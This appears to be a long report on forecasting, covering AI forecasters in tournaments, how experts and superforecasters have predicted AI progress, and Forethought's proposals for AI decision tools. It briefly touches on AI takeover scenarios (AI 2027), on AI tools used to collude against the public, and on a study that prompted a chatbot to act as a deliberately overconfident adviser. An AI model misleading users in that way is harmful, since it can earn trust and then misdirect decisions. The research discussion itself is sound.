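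The Metaculus Cup is an open tournament in which bots and people compete on the same leaderboard. Preseen's system finished third in the spring 2026 tournament. On August 20, partway through the summer tournament, AI systems held five of the top ten places. A bot called laertes was first with about 661 points, and the best human had 621.

De Neufville compares these tournaments to exhibition matches. Unlike bots, people may skip questions or forget to update their forecasts. In the Spring Cup, a simple bot that Metaculus ran as a baseline ranked 33rd against 1,130 people, in the top 3%. It also ranked 33rd when compared with only the 54 people who had forecast on more than three-quarters of the questions, so most of the people it beat had skipped at least a quarter of them. Skipped questions and missed updates don't account for a first-place finish, since the humans near the top are usually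 diligent too.

Metaculus (2026) lists the Fall Cup as running until January 1, 2027, so it has no final result yet.

### Is there a ceiling?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams using simple software tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They reasoned that much of what happens is unpredictable to anyone, and that good human forecasters are already close to the limit of what can be predicted.

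The ties of 2026 are consistent with this, but they could also occur partway through a steady improvement that was about to carry AI past people. AI progress has been faster than many expected. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, cites a podcast in which the forecaster Nate Silver expected AI to take 10 to 15 years to match the best humans, while the economist Tyler Cowen, who turned out to be much closer, expected it to take one or two.

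To refute Narayanan and Kapoor, AI systems would have to beat teams of trained forecasters clearly and repeatedly on geopolitical questions, with the teams free to discuss, update their forecasts and use tools. Cassi's one-point lead on ForecastBench's market questions falls well short of this, since the superforecasters worked mostly alone and many of the questions weren't geopolitical. The Metaculus contests come closer, but the bots haven't won one, and the questions also cover topics such as car sales and the weather.

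Someone would also have to decide beforehand how large a lead counts as "meaningful." A consistent lead of 5 points on Metaculus's scale would be like saying 84% where the professionals say 80%. That would settle whether AI is more accurate, but few ministers would act differently because of it. If forecasts are already about as accurate as they can get, the more important change may be that a ministry can afford thousands of good ones.

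### Questions that begin with "if"

Most decisions depend on conditional questions, such as what will happen to unemployment if a government adopts a jobs program. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions around late 2025 and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The systems did not seem to fully understand the questions. Experts told Alexander that they expect gradual improvement, and that AI is probably still behind top superforecasters on such questions. The institute is preparing a new experiment to measure the gap, with results expected within months.

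Even a good conditional forecast can mislead, as with the jobs program that appeared to raise unemployment because the government was more likely to adopt it in bad times. AI forecasters might avoid this problem because they can forecast each combination of circumstances separately. A good system would predict 3% unemployment with the program and 4% without it in good times, and 7% and 8% in bad times. Good and bad times are equally likely, so unemployment averages 5% with the program and 6% without it, and the difference of one point is the program's true benefit.

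Ten yes/no circumstances produce 1,024 combinations. No human panel would work through them all, but for an AI system the main obstacle is the cost of computing. The method fails if the system leaves out a circumstance that matters, however many others it includes. Alexander says at least one company already tries something similar, but no studies show how well it works.

The institute plans to test such forecasts using Freeciv, a free strategy game modeled on *Civilization*. Researchers can save a game, change one decision, and play both versions forward many times to measure the decision's effect. They can then compare how well AI systems make ordinary, conditional and causal forecasts, which should show whether a system confuses correlation with cause in the game. A system that avoids this mistake in Freeciv may still make it when forecasting a real economy, where nobody knows all the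 rules.

### AI forecasters on the four tests

The best AI systems are about as accurate as top human forecasters on short-term questions with clear answers. Metaculus's contests are better evidence for this than ForecastBench's comparison with 2024. There is much less evidence that AI systems can beat a heavily traded market. They also make recognizable mistakes. De Neufville mentions systems that can't open certain web pages, misapply probability, or rely too heavily on their own reasoning.

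The questions cover many subjects but only short periods. Metaculus's spring contest included topics from elections to nuclear risk, but every question closed within about five months. Good Judgment notes that the ForecastBench questions resolved so far are also mostly short-term. AI systems have also been too cautious in forecasting progress in AI.

It is too early to know whether institutions will keep using AI forecasters. In one early use, Bright Line Watch, which monitors the state of American democracy, publishes probabilities and reasoning from three companies' systems beside those of experts and the Metaculus community (*July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales*, 2026). Low cost alone won't bring in ministries and companies, since expense was never the main reason they didn't use superforecasters. But AI forecasters avoid two problems that hurt corporate prediction markets: they give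 reasons for their forecasts, and a manager can ask for one in private, without a public price that would embarrass anyone.

There is no good evidence yet that AI forecasts affect decisions. Privacy could make any effect worse, because a manager who dislikes one forecast can reword the question and ask again. Experts and officials who leave forecasting to AI also lose the benefit that Harford sees in making forecasts themselves. Carissa Véliz, a critic of prediction whom Harford quotes, worries about who controls the systems, because a forecast that many people trust can help bring about what it predicts.

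## How well people and machines have predicted AI progress

For forecasting to improve decisions about AI, it has to work on questions about AI. A government deciding whether to require safety tests wants to know when models will be able to do dangerous things, and a good record on elections and interest rates is only indirect evidence that forecasters can predict this. A good average score can also hide poor forecasts about AI. A forecaster with a Brier score of 0.07 on 96 ordinary questions and a very poor 0.80 on four about AI averages about 0.10, close to the best scores on ForecastBench.

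Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly" and says that top forecasters, both human and AI, have underestimated its progress every year. Alexander's earlier article, *Through a Glass Darkly*, reported a milder version of the problem on Metaculus. Its forecasts beat a simple formula based on past frequencies by 1.25 points across 1,373 yes/no questions, but by only 0.88 points on the 56 about AI, though these may just have been harder.

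### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in threats such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They had to explain their forecasts and could win prizes for good explanations. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved.

The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group assigned to four AI results that later occurred.

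| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Specialists and superforecasters both expected slower AI progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. Yet over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate. The specialists were too optimistic about climate technology, and their forecast for hydrogen was worse than the superforecasters'. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50.

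As usual, combining forecasts improved accuracy, with the median forecast about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasters. But individuals didn't beat two simple rules, "nothing will change" and "the current trend will continue," and even the median didn't beat the trend rule.

*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives the superforecasters' median date for advanced AI as 2060 and the specialists' as 2046, though only nine specialists answered. The organizers also wanted to know whether people who forecast accurately in the short term tended to share a view of long-term risk, which would be a reason to take that view more seriously. The correlations between short-term accuracy and views on long-term risk were all close to zero. With 38 questions, many of them about unlikely events that didn't happen, the analysis could easily have missed a modest link.

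One question due in 2030 should separate the groups more clearly. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and specialists a 9% chance, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists.

### Mathematics came early

In June 2025 the institute began a monthly survey of experts in computer science, economics, industry and policy, along with superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first results from the survey's 339 experts. The median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of problems that might each take a mathematics PhD student several days. The median member of the public expected 50%.

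In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reports that AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd, who sits on the panel, had predicted 32% for the end of 2026, which was more optimistic than most forecasts but still too low. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a coding benchmark, Todd forecast 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average forecast, but AI had already reached 53% by the end of 2025. Todd had argued publicly that AI would advance quickly and chose which forecasts to discuss, but several of the worst misses are Todd's own, and the scores are easy to check.

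The biggest surprise came in September 2026, when OpenAI announced an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations of fluid flow. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute selected in 2000, only one of which mathematicians had solved. In December 2024, more than 1,000 published AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem of this sort. Nine months later, the panel's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters put the chance of a solution that year at 5%.

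These forecasts weren't equally bad, and the 2054 date is much harder to defend than the others. A 5% event should happen one time in twenty, so one such surprise is weak evidence against the forecast. The panel's 60% by 2040 is also consistent with an early solution, though if the chance was the same every year, it implies only about 6% for the first year.

The panel's experts also disagreed widely around the median. A quarter of them put the chance by 2040 above 81%, and another quarter put it below 30%. Todd names former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt as one of the few people who predicted the breakthrough, but when many people make bold predictions, a few will be right by luck.

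### Forecasts that held up

Some forecasts of AI progress have been accurate, and others have been too early. In 2016, 352 AI researchers estimated when machines would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry and writing a high-school history essay. When Alexander checked in 2023, the history essay had come that year, as predicted, while six milestones had come earlier than the researchers' median dates and six had come later or were overdue.

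The organizers repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with the same wording and mostly different researchers. This time nine milestones came early and none came late. The researchers expected AI to play poker at a championship level in 2027, although a program had already done so in 2019. ChatGPT appeared three months after the survey and reached five milestones that the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years.

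Alexander suspects that many respondents have a sense of how far off something feels rather than a date in mind. Someone who said in both surveys that an essay-writing machine was seven years away would have been exactly right in 2016 and badly wrong in 2022. The forecasts partly fit this pattern, since the predicted date for the median milestone moved three years later in the six years between surveys. The 2016 survey's success was therefore probably partly luck.

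The 2016 survey's forecasts also look less accurate now than they did in 2023, when nobody could yet check the more distant dates. Respondents had expected AI to prove theorems good enough for a top mathematics journal in 2066. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

The wording of the questions also had a large effect. The 2016 respondents gave 2061 as the median date by which machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, but 2138 as the date by which machines could do the same for every occupation. The 77-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view. The date that the Delphi experts gave for machine intelligence in 1964 had also depended on the wording.

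The best evidence that forecasters don't generally underestimate AI progress comes from a survey in which 421 people predicted how AI would advance during 2025. These are some of the results Epoch AI published.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
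| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technological change as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts were good overall, and the FrontierMath one was almost perfect. Most respondents had found the survey through the newsletter and social media posts of AI Digest, which ran it, and half expected machines to outdo human workers at everything by 2030. Those expectations may have kept them from forecasting too cautiously, but respondents who expected such machines sooner forecast no better than those who expected them later. The respondents also had an easier task than the expert panel because they were looking only a year ahead. Some already knew that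 a new OpenAI model had raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to 24%.

### AI 2027 and the company leaders

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research and reaching superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, compared its early predictions with events. They expressed each result as a pace, so that 50% means a change took twice as long as predicted. For example, the scenario predicted that an AI company would reach a $500 billion valuation in June 2025, about two months after publication. OpenAI reached it in October, after about six months, which is roughly a third of the predicted pace.

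The graders, who had written the predictions themselves, estimated that overall progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in July 2026 they raised the estimate to about 75%. The figure depends on the method of averaging. They judged their own predictions too fast, which self-interest would not have led them to do.

This comparison may already be out of date. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, estimated in fall 2026 that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the speedup. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that this would put AI's contribution to research five months ahead of *AI 2027*. The scenario can overestimate how fast company valuations grow while still underestimating the speed of research, which matters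 far more to the events it describes.

Heads of AI companies have also predicted progress too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists missed predictions by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that AI would write 90% of code, by Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and by OpenAI's Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The site picks the most publicized predictions and counts one that comes true a month late as a miss. Todd judges the leaders less harshly, saying that what they promised within six months usually took six to 18.

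Todd and most other forecasters were also right that AI would have little effect on GDP and employment by now. This was the safe prediction, since large economies rarely change much in 18 months, but people who assumed that better benchmark scores would quickly transform the economy were wrong.

### Why so many forecasts were slow

Good forecasters start from how often something has happened before, and this habit can fail when change speeds up. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (Sempere, 2023) gives the example of a catastrophe with a 2% chance each year. Someone who always says 0% will have a perfect score until it happens, which takes about 50 years on average. In the year of the catastrophe, their Brier score is 1.00, only slightly worse than the 0.96 of someone who said 2%. A good record over quiet years is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster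 understands the risk.

Hadshar reports that superforecasters in the 2022 tournament expected spending on the largest AI training runs to grow by 6% to 11% a year, while experts expected 6% to 20%. Epoch AI's estimates put the growth at between 34% and 91% a year. At 11% a year, spending takes nearly seven years to double, compared with less than two and a half at 34%. Forecasters who expected spending to grow so slowly had good reason to expect test scores to rise slowly too.

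Continuing the trend would have done better in several cases. In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues fitted a straight line to AI systems' past scores on ForecastBench and projected that they would match superforecasters in late 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute announced likely parity in July 2026. On the expert panel, the median superforecaster had expected AI to beat the benchmark's superforecasters in 2028, while the median expert expected this in 2030 and the public in 2033, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. The 2028 forecast could still prove right, because it was about when AI would beat superforecasters, not match them.

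Trends can also speed up. Many people who underestimated AI companies' revenue in 2025 had assumed it would keep growing by a factor of two to three each year, but it grew by a factor of 4.8. Todd says nobody knew in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd's forecasts often fell between the old trend and the new one. That was a reasonable hedge, but the faster trend continued.

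Misreading benchmark curves is another part of the explanation. Todd had not fully appreciated that when progress is steady, a rise from 2% to 4% can be as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. Suppose the ratio of solved to unsolved problems quadruples every six months. A score of 2% then rises to 8%, 25%, 57%, 84% and 95%. Someone who expects the first gain of about six points to repeat every six months will forecast only 30% for the date when the score reaches 95%.

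The curve explains why forecasters expected slow progress on FrontierMath, but people who know about it can overshoot. Some of the 2025 respondents predicted a score near 90% on SWE-bench Verified because scores usually climb quickly after the halfway point, but the score only reached 81%. The curve also can't explain the surprise about the Millennium problems, which have no gradually rising score. Todd had expected a wider gap between problems with known answers and problems that need a new idea.

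Some experts told Alexander that there may be no anomaly. The argument for this view is that the misses have a common cause. If the four AI results in the 2022 tournament had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would put the chance of all four happening at about 1 in 32,000. But faster-than-expected progress in language models could produce all four. If the results were as closely linked as possible, the chance would be 2.3%, the superforecasters' probability for the least likely one. Similarly, ChatGPT alone accounts for five of the nine early milestones in the 2022 survey.

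That is a good defense of any single set of forecasts, but a weaker one of the whole record. People who made forecasts in 2025 could see how the 2022 forecasts had turned out, and many still underestimated the pace of progress. Combining more forecasts wouldn't have helped much, because people and AI systems erred in the same direction.

### Can forecasters correct for it?

Some forecasters have learned from their mistakes. In contests on AI benchmarks that the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, both specialists and superforecasters at first predicted far too little progress, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). By the second year, machine-learning researchers had become better calibrated, while superforecasters were still underestimating progress. AI researchers in general have also revised their forecasts quickly.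 In the 2023 survey covered in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), their median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 13 years earlier than in the survey a year before.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares forecasts from summer 2025 with forecasts from April and May 2026 of how large AI's impact will be by 2040, on a ten-level scale. Experts' average rose by 0.20 levels, less than superforecasters' 0.39. Respondents also predicted the length of software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The starting point was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for an Anthropic model.

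But superforecasters may no longer expect slower AI progress than experts do. Their median date for AI to manage eight-hour tasks at that success rate was 2028, two years earlier than the experts' date.

The *AI 2027* forecasters have moved their dates both earlier and later. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explain that Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 because of new test results, an estimate of a faster trend, and a lower bar for what such a system would have to do. In November the team forecast that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027. Good forecasters should revise often as evidence arrives, but a policymaker who relied on the February figures would have had to change the plan twice by the end of the year.

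Forecasters can also revise their predictions too much. One Metaculus forecast for general AI started at 2055, fell to 2033 after OpenAI released GPT-3, and then moved later again. It dropped sharply in April 2022, mostly in response to papers that confirmed what many forecasters already believed. Expecting everything sooner would have improved the forecasts for mathematics and revenue but worsened those for SWE-bench and public concern.

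Forecasters could avoid some of this by deciding beforehand what evidence would change their minds. In a pilot survey by METR (2025), eight experts and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would become three times faster if AI were outperforming human researchers on month-long open-ended projects. Their median answers were only 20.5% and 18%, respectively. They agreed that they would learn little from AI beating people at day-long tasks, since many already expected it by 2027. The percentages are rough because there were so few participants, but answers like these let us check later whether people updated as they said they would.

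Wider ranges would also improve forecasts. Carlini, a computer scientist, asked readers to forecast AI progress by giving ranges they were 90% sure would contain the answer. On one question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and so far apart that no outcome could fall within more than half of them. People who expected fast progress and people who expected little were both overconfident.

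### Forecasts of AI progress on the four tests

Forecasters who follow AI closely can accurately predict benchmark results a year ahead. Over longer periods, experts and superforecasters have mostly predicted slower progress than occurred. Their forecasts have often been no better than a line drawn through past results, although superforecasters' methods worked very well for world politics.

Successful forecasts of AI progress have mostly been about the technology itself. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that the technical predictions in Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* mostly held up, including chatbots that write notes to themselves while reasoning. The essay's predictions about politics and culture, such as the internet splitting into separate ideological networks, mostly didn't. *AI 2027* predicted that China would centralize its AI laboratories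 by mid-2026, but they still compete independently. Governments need both kinds of forecast, because how much time they have depends partly on how companies, voters and rival countries respond.

These forecasts have an audience. Alexander thinks people in AI safety are much easier to persuade to use forecasts than politicians are, and the expert panel chose participants whom policymakers would be likely to consult. But readers may not use the forecasts regularly when making decisions, and most of these surveys are too new to show whether officials will keep consulting them.

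There is no good evidence that any of these forecasts has improved a decision, and one that underestimates the pace of progress could make decisions worse. An official who relied on the researchers' date of 2054 would have seen no reason in 2025 to prepare for AI that could solve famous open problems in mathematics. The panel's wide disagreement would have been a better guide, because it implied a serious chance of an early breakthrough even though the median expert didn't expect one.

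## Proposals for using AI to improve decisions about advanced AI

Governments and AI companies have to make decisions about AI while it advances faster than most forecasters expected. Forethought, a research organization that studies how the world could handle advanced AI, proposes using AI systems to help them. Its papers from 2024 to 2026 describe tools that would track who has been reliable, forecast events, explore strategies and negotiate agreements. Forethought calls this "AI for epistemics." (Epistemics here means the ways people work out what to believe.)

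Lukas Finnveden makes the strongest case for using AI to improve these decisions in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024). Hardly any powerful people want AI to seize control or humanity to die out, so Finnveden thinks most of the risk comes from "unforced errors" by people who underestimate the danger. Finnveden's estimate of the probability of an AI takeover would fall by more than half if people were going to have well-calibrated beliefs about it. The most important users of these tools would be governments and the leading AI companies, which will make the biggest decisions and have early access to the best models.

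This argument depends on people avoiding dangers they see clearly. But a company may build a system it considers dangerous because it expects a rival to build one anyway, and a better forecast won't change that. Forethought recognizes this problem, which is one reason its plans include tools for negotiation.

The tools also have to arrive in time. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, 2025) argues that even a small speedup could matter if it changes the order in which capabilities appear. Suppose AI that can help someone make a dangerous virus will arrive in March, and AI that can reliably screen for such attempts in June. Speeding up the screening tool by four months would make it arrive first. One group can speed up a protective tool alone, whereas delaying a dangerous technology usually requires many groups to agree.

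Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest that about 30% of people working on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) should already focus on such tools. They concede that extra effort might speed up obviously profitable applications by only weeks or months. That probably applies to forecasting, where several companies already compete.

### How the tools would work

Reliability tracking would make it harder for public figures and organizations to avoid being judged on their past statements. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) describes a program that would collect someone's statements, date them, and sort them into factual claims, predictions and promises. A language model would check the factual claims against primary sources, the predictions against events, and the promises against what the person did. Readers would see a separate rating for each type of statement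 and could look up the reasons for it.

Vague statements are hard to score. An executive's claim that AI would "soon write most code" might come true at one company but not across the industry. Forethought suggests averaging over the plausible readings, so if the program gives 60% of the weight to the reading that came true, the executive scores 0.6. But the score then depends heavily on who sets the weights. People could also protect their ratings by saying only dull things or deleting old posts, so the program would have to track both.

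Early prototypes exist. Forethought estimates that a record for one person would cost between a few cents and a few hundred dollars. It expects cost to be less of a problem than lawsuits and unreliable people who attack the ratings or set up rival ones.

The forecasting tool in Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) would start from the loose questions that officials ask, such as "How good will UK AI be in 2 years?" The system might turn this into narrower questions about how British models rank on certain tests and how much computing power the country has. It would forecast each one, then explain how the answers might differ from what the user had in mind. AI can already do the forecasting step about as well as top human forecasters. The other two steps matter because earlier forecasting platforms often asked questions that no official needed answered.

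A related tool would explore the possible consequences of a decision. The user describes a situation and a proposed action, such as compulsory safety tests for new AI models. Language models play the companies and governments involved, while another model acts as a "game master" and determines the outcome of their moves. The system runs the simulation hundreds of times and looks for patterns.

If companies move abroad in 120 of 400 runs, the 30% measures how often one game master's stories end that way, though a minister might read it as the chance of it happening. More runs reduce random variation but don't correct the game master's mistakes, just as averaging estimates doesn't remove errors that everyone shares. Forethought accepts that nobody can check a scenario about 2030 until 2030, but thinks the exercise is still useful for widening the range of possibilities people consider.

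Automated negotiation would give each side an AI delegate that learns what its client wants. The delegates would talk through a neutral AI mediator, which could receive confidential information from each side without passing it on. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* suggests this could find complicated deals that people with limited time miss.

Suppose a regulator and a company are negotiating through a mediator over how long to test a model before release. The regulator would accept four months or more, and the company would accept six months or less. If both tell the truth, the mediator might propose five. If the company falsely says its limit is five, the midpoint drops to four and a half. But if the regulator also exaggerates and asks for at least five and a half, the mediator finds no overlap and there is no deal, even though anything from four to six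 months would have suited both. Forethought hopes to make lying rarely worthwhile, but notes that theorists have proved that no mediator can completely remove the incentive to lie without giving up many good deals.

Simpler tools for groups already exist. Forethought mentions the Habermas Machine, a 2024 research system that helps groups find statements they can agree on, and Chord, a facilitation service. Diplomats could use them to handle large consultations. At a panel described in Digital Watch's *How AI Is Transforming Diplomacy and Conflict Management* (2026), Gabriela Ramos recalled that UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics had involved 55,000 public comments and the positions of 193 countries. But high-stakes negotiation needs security that isn't available yet, and nobody knows how to make an AI delegate reliably pursue its client's real interests. Forethought also warns that AI companies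 could use such tools to collude against the public.

### Which answers can anyone check?

Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* predicts that as AI takes over more research and programming, anyone with enough computing power will be able to build these tools quickly. It argues that the difficulty will then shift toward getting people to trust the right tools and making the tools accurate on questions where accuracy is hard to judge.

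Forecasting is the easiest case because its questions eventually get answers. Developers can score a system's forecasts, change the system, and see whether the scores improve. Users can check the same scores before deciding how much to trust the system.

Long-range forecasts resolve too late to be much help in improving forecasting methods. Five rounds of testing and improvement take 15 months if the questions resolve in three months, and 50 years if they resolve in ten years. Forethought suggests training models only on text from before a certain date. A model trained on nothing written after 2000 could forecast the following decade, and developers could score its forecasts today. This would speed up the rounds, provided no later information had leaked into the training data, but a method that worked for the 2000s might fail during much faster technological change.

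Conceptual questions have no date on which someone can look up the answer. One example is whether an AI system can be conscious. If people get this wrong, they might mistreat minds that can suffer, or hand the future to machines that experience nothing. Developers could train a model to give explanations that people find illuminating, but people are bad at telling a correct explanation from a satisfying one, so the training could make the model more persuasive without making it more accurate. Using other AI systems as judges helps only if their errors shrink over time instead of accumulating.

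Forethought also fears that people will keep trusting an untrustworthy early tool. A mediocre fact-checking tool might attract many users because it came first, then recommend itself over better rivals. Forethought still favors early adoption, arguing that some tool will come first anyway, and wants outsiders to be able to audit how the tools work.

Delphi's history makes this fear plausible, since institutions used it for decades with little evidence that its forecasts were accurate. But collective-intelligence technologies have more often been neglected. Goldhaber, who promotes such tools, admits in *A Knowledge Commons for the 21st Century* that many overambitious earlier projects achieved very little, and says uptake is probably the biggest challenge. Forethought adds that even a useful tool needs a particular person inside the organization to stake their reputation on it. Corporate prediction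 markets also depended on this kind of support.

### An experiment with a deliberately bad adviser

An accurate AI system improves decisions only if people do better after consulting it. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2025), in *AI-augmented predictions*, tested this with 991 people recruited online. On November 21, 2023, the participants forecast six numbers for the end of December, such as how many migrants would reach Europe by sea that month. Each could consult a chatbot and had to do so at least once.

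The researchers randomly gave people one of three chatbots. Two ran on GPT-4 Turbo, then one of the best models available. The researchers told one to reason like a superforecaster and the other to be overconfident and ignore how often similar things had happened. The third was a much weaker model with instructions not to forecast.

This table shows the average errors, measured in standard deviations of the errors in the group whose chatbot gave no forecasts. Lower is better.

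| Question | No forecasts | Good adviser | Bad adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| US transport share index | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Migrants arriving in Europe by sea | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Computing power of the Bitcoin network | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 |
| Commercial flights in a day | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| AI papers posted in a month | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Dollar–ruble exchange rate | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
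| Average | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |

The good adviser cut the average error by 24% and the bad one by 28%, a difference that could easily be luck. Most of the bad adviser's apparent lead came from the Bitcoin question. Without it, the good adviser cut errors by 41% and the bad one by 29%. The researchers made that comparison after seeing the data, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

It is strange that the bad adviser helped at all, because when the researchers asked the chatbots directly, it was less accurate than the good one on every question. Its figure for migrants was nearly six times too high. Its figure for flights was 46% too high, while the good adviser's was 4% too low. Yet people with the bad adviser forecast flights more accurately, so they can't simply have copied the chatbots' figures.

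One likely explanation is that both advisers gave people a rough sense of scale. Few people know whether the world has ten thousand commercial flights a day or ten million, and before the researchers trimmed extreme answers, average errors on some questions differed between groups by as much as a thousandfold. But the experiment can't confirm this explanation because, as the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) points out, it did not isolate what caused the improvement.

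Schoenegger and colleagues also gave the third group a weak chatbot so that everyone would spend similar effort on the task, which means the study didn't compare people using AI with people working alone. A minister's advisers, who already know roughly how large the relevant numbers are, might gain much less than the participants did. But the two AI advisers in the study had no internet access and were far weaker than current models, so today's systems might help more.

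The result weakens the hope that users will notice a bad tool and stop using it. People with the bad adviser did better than people with no adviser, so they would have learned from experience to trust it. An adviser with faulty reasoning could gain people's trust on simple questions and then mislead them on a question where they needed more than a sense of scale.

Shared advice may also make people's mistakes more alike. Schoenegger and colleagues tested whether the advisers made a group's combined forecast less accurate and found no consistent evidence that they did. Spiro still worries about many people privately consulting one authoritative source. Committee members who have all asked the same model may seem to have reached agreement independently.

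Officials more often need to predict what a policy would do than quantities such as the number of flights. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) had AI predict the results of economic trials from the researchers' preregistered plans. The predictions were good on average, and their uncertainty ranges were fairly well calibrated. The ranges were also wider for effects that were harder to predict, so an official could see when to be careful.

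Officials often have no trial to consult, so Vivalt argues that AI forecasts are worth having if they beat human guesses. But a government can't easily randomize a safety law across a handful of AI companies, so there will be few trials to check AI's advice on regulating AI.

### Trials in British government and at Cambridge

Nesta, a British innovation charity, has built an AI tool called Policy Atlas that finds and summarizes research on policies around the world. In *What are the most impactful use cases for AI in policymaking?*, Kanders (2026) reports on pilots with 40 users at the health department and 10 at the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the British government. The users tried the tool on real policy questions over several weeks, while Nesta collected usage data and comments and held short interviews.

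Users liked the tool most for giving a quick overview and showing what other countries had tried. One researcher at the health department said it had saved a lot of time, but that understanding and weighing the evidence took as long as before. That could become a problem if the tool triples the number of options on a minister's list without adding time to judge them, because each option would get a third of the attention.

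Nesta is reporting on its own product, and comments and usage data can show only whether officials find it helpful. To learn whether it improves policy, someone would have to compare the advice officials write with and without it.

At Cambridge, Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle compared four ways of analyzing 63 United Nations documents about AI, published between 2017 and 2024. The task was to label important passages and group the labels into themes. Leam (2026), in *AI archetypes for policy analysis*, summarizes the results:

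| Method | What it produced |
|---|---|
| Five experts reading closely | The deepest analysis, including unstated assumptions that the AI models missed |
| Statistical model that finds words used together | 14 rough topics, with no quotations to support them |
| Analyst working with a customized GPT-4 chatbot | 713 labels with quotations, which the researchers grouped into 12 themes |
| Script that sent each document to a GPT model | 473 labels with quotations and 57 overlapping themes, later merged into 9 |

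All four methods found the same main subjects, such as human rights and security. Turobov and Coyle thought an analyst using a chatbot best balanced depth and coverage, though the chatbot's output sometimes included fabrications and needed checking throughout.

The researchers had to decide how to merge 57 themes into nine, although the script looked fully automatic. For example, if the documents treat military AI and election interference separately, one merging rule might put both under "security," while another might keep elections as a separate theme. A minister who reads only the nine headings would not know that someone had made this choice. A better model could have avoided some of the 2024 chatbot's faults, but someone would still have had to choose the rule.

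The study compared analyses but did not compare the decisions that people might base on them. Both methods that used language models sent the documents to an outside company, which is a practical problem for anyone regulating AI companies and which a department's own data rules might forbid.

### Would officials act on better advice?

Laura Gilbert, who has worked in the British government, argues in *How AI can transform policymaking* (2026) that officials should use AI tools. Gilbert more than once watched four men from the same school invent a policy overnight in Downing Street, over pizza and beer, to be announced the next morning. An AI system that summarized the evidence decently in ten minutes would surely improve on that process.

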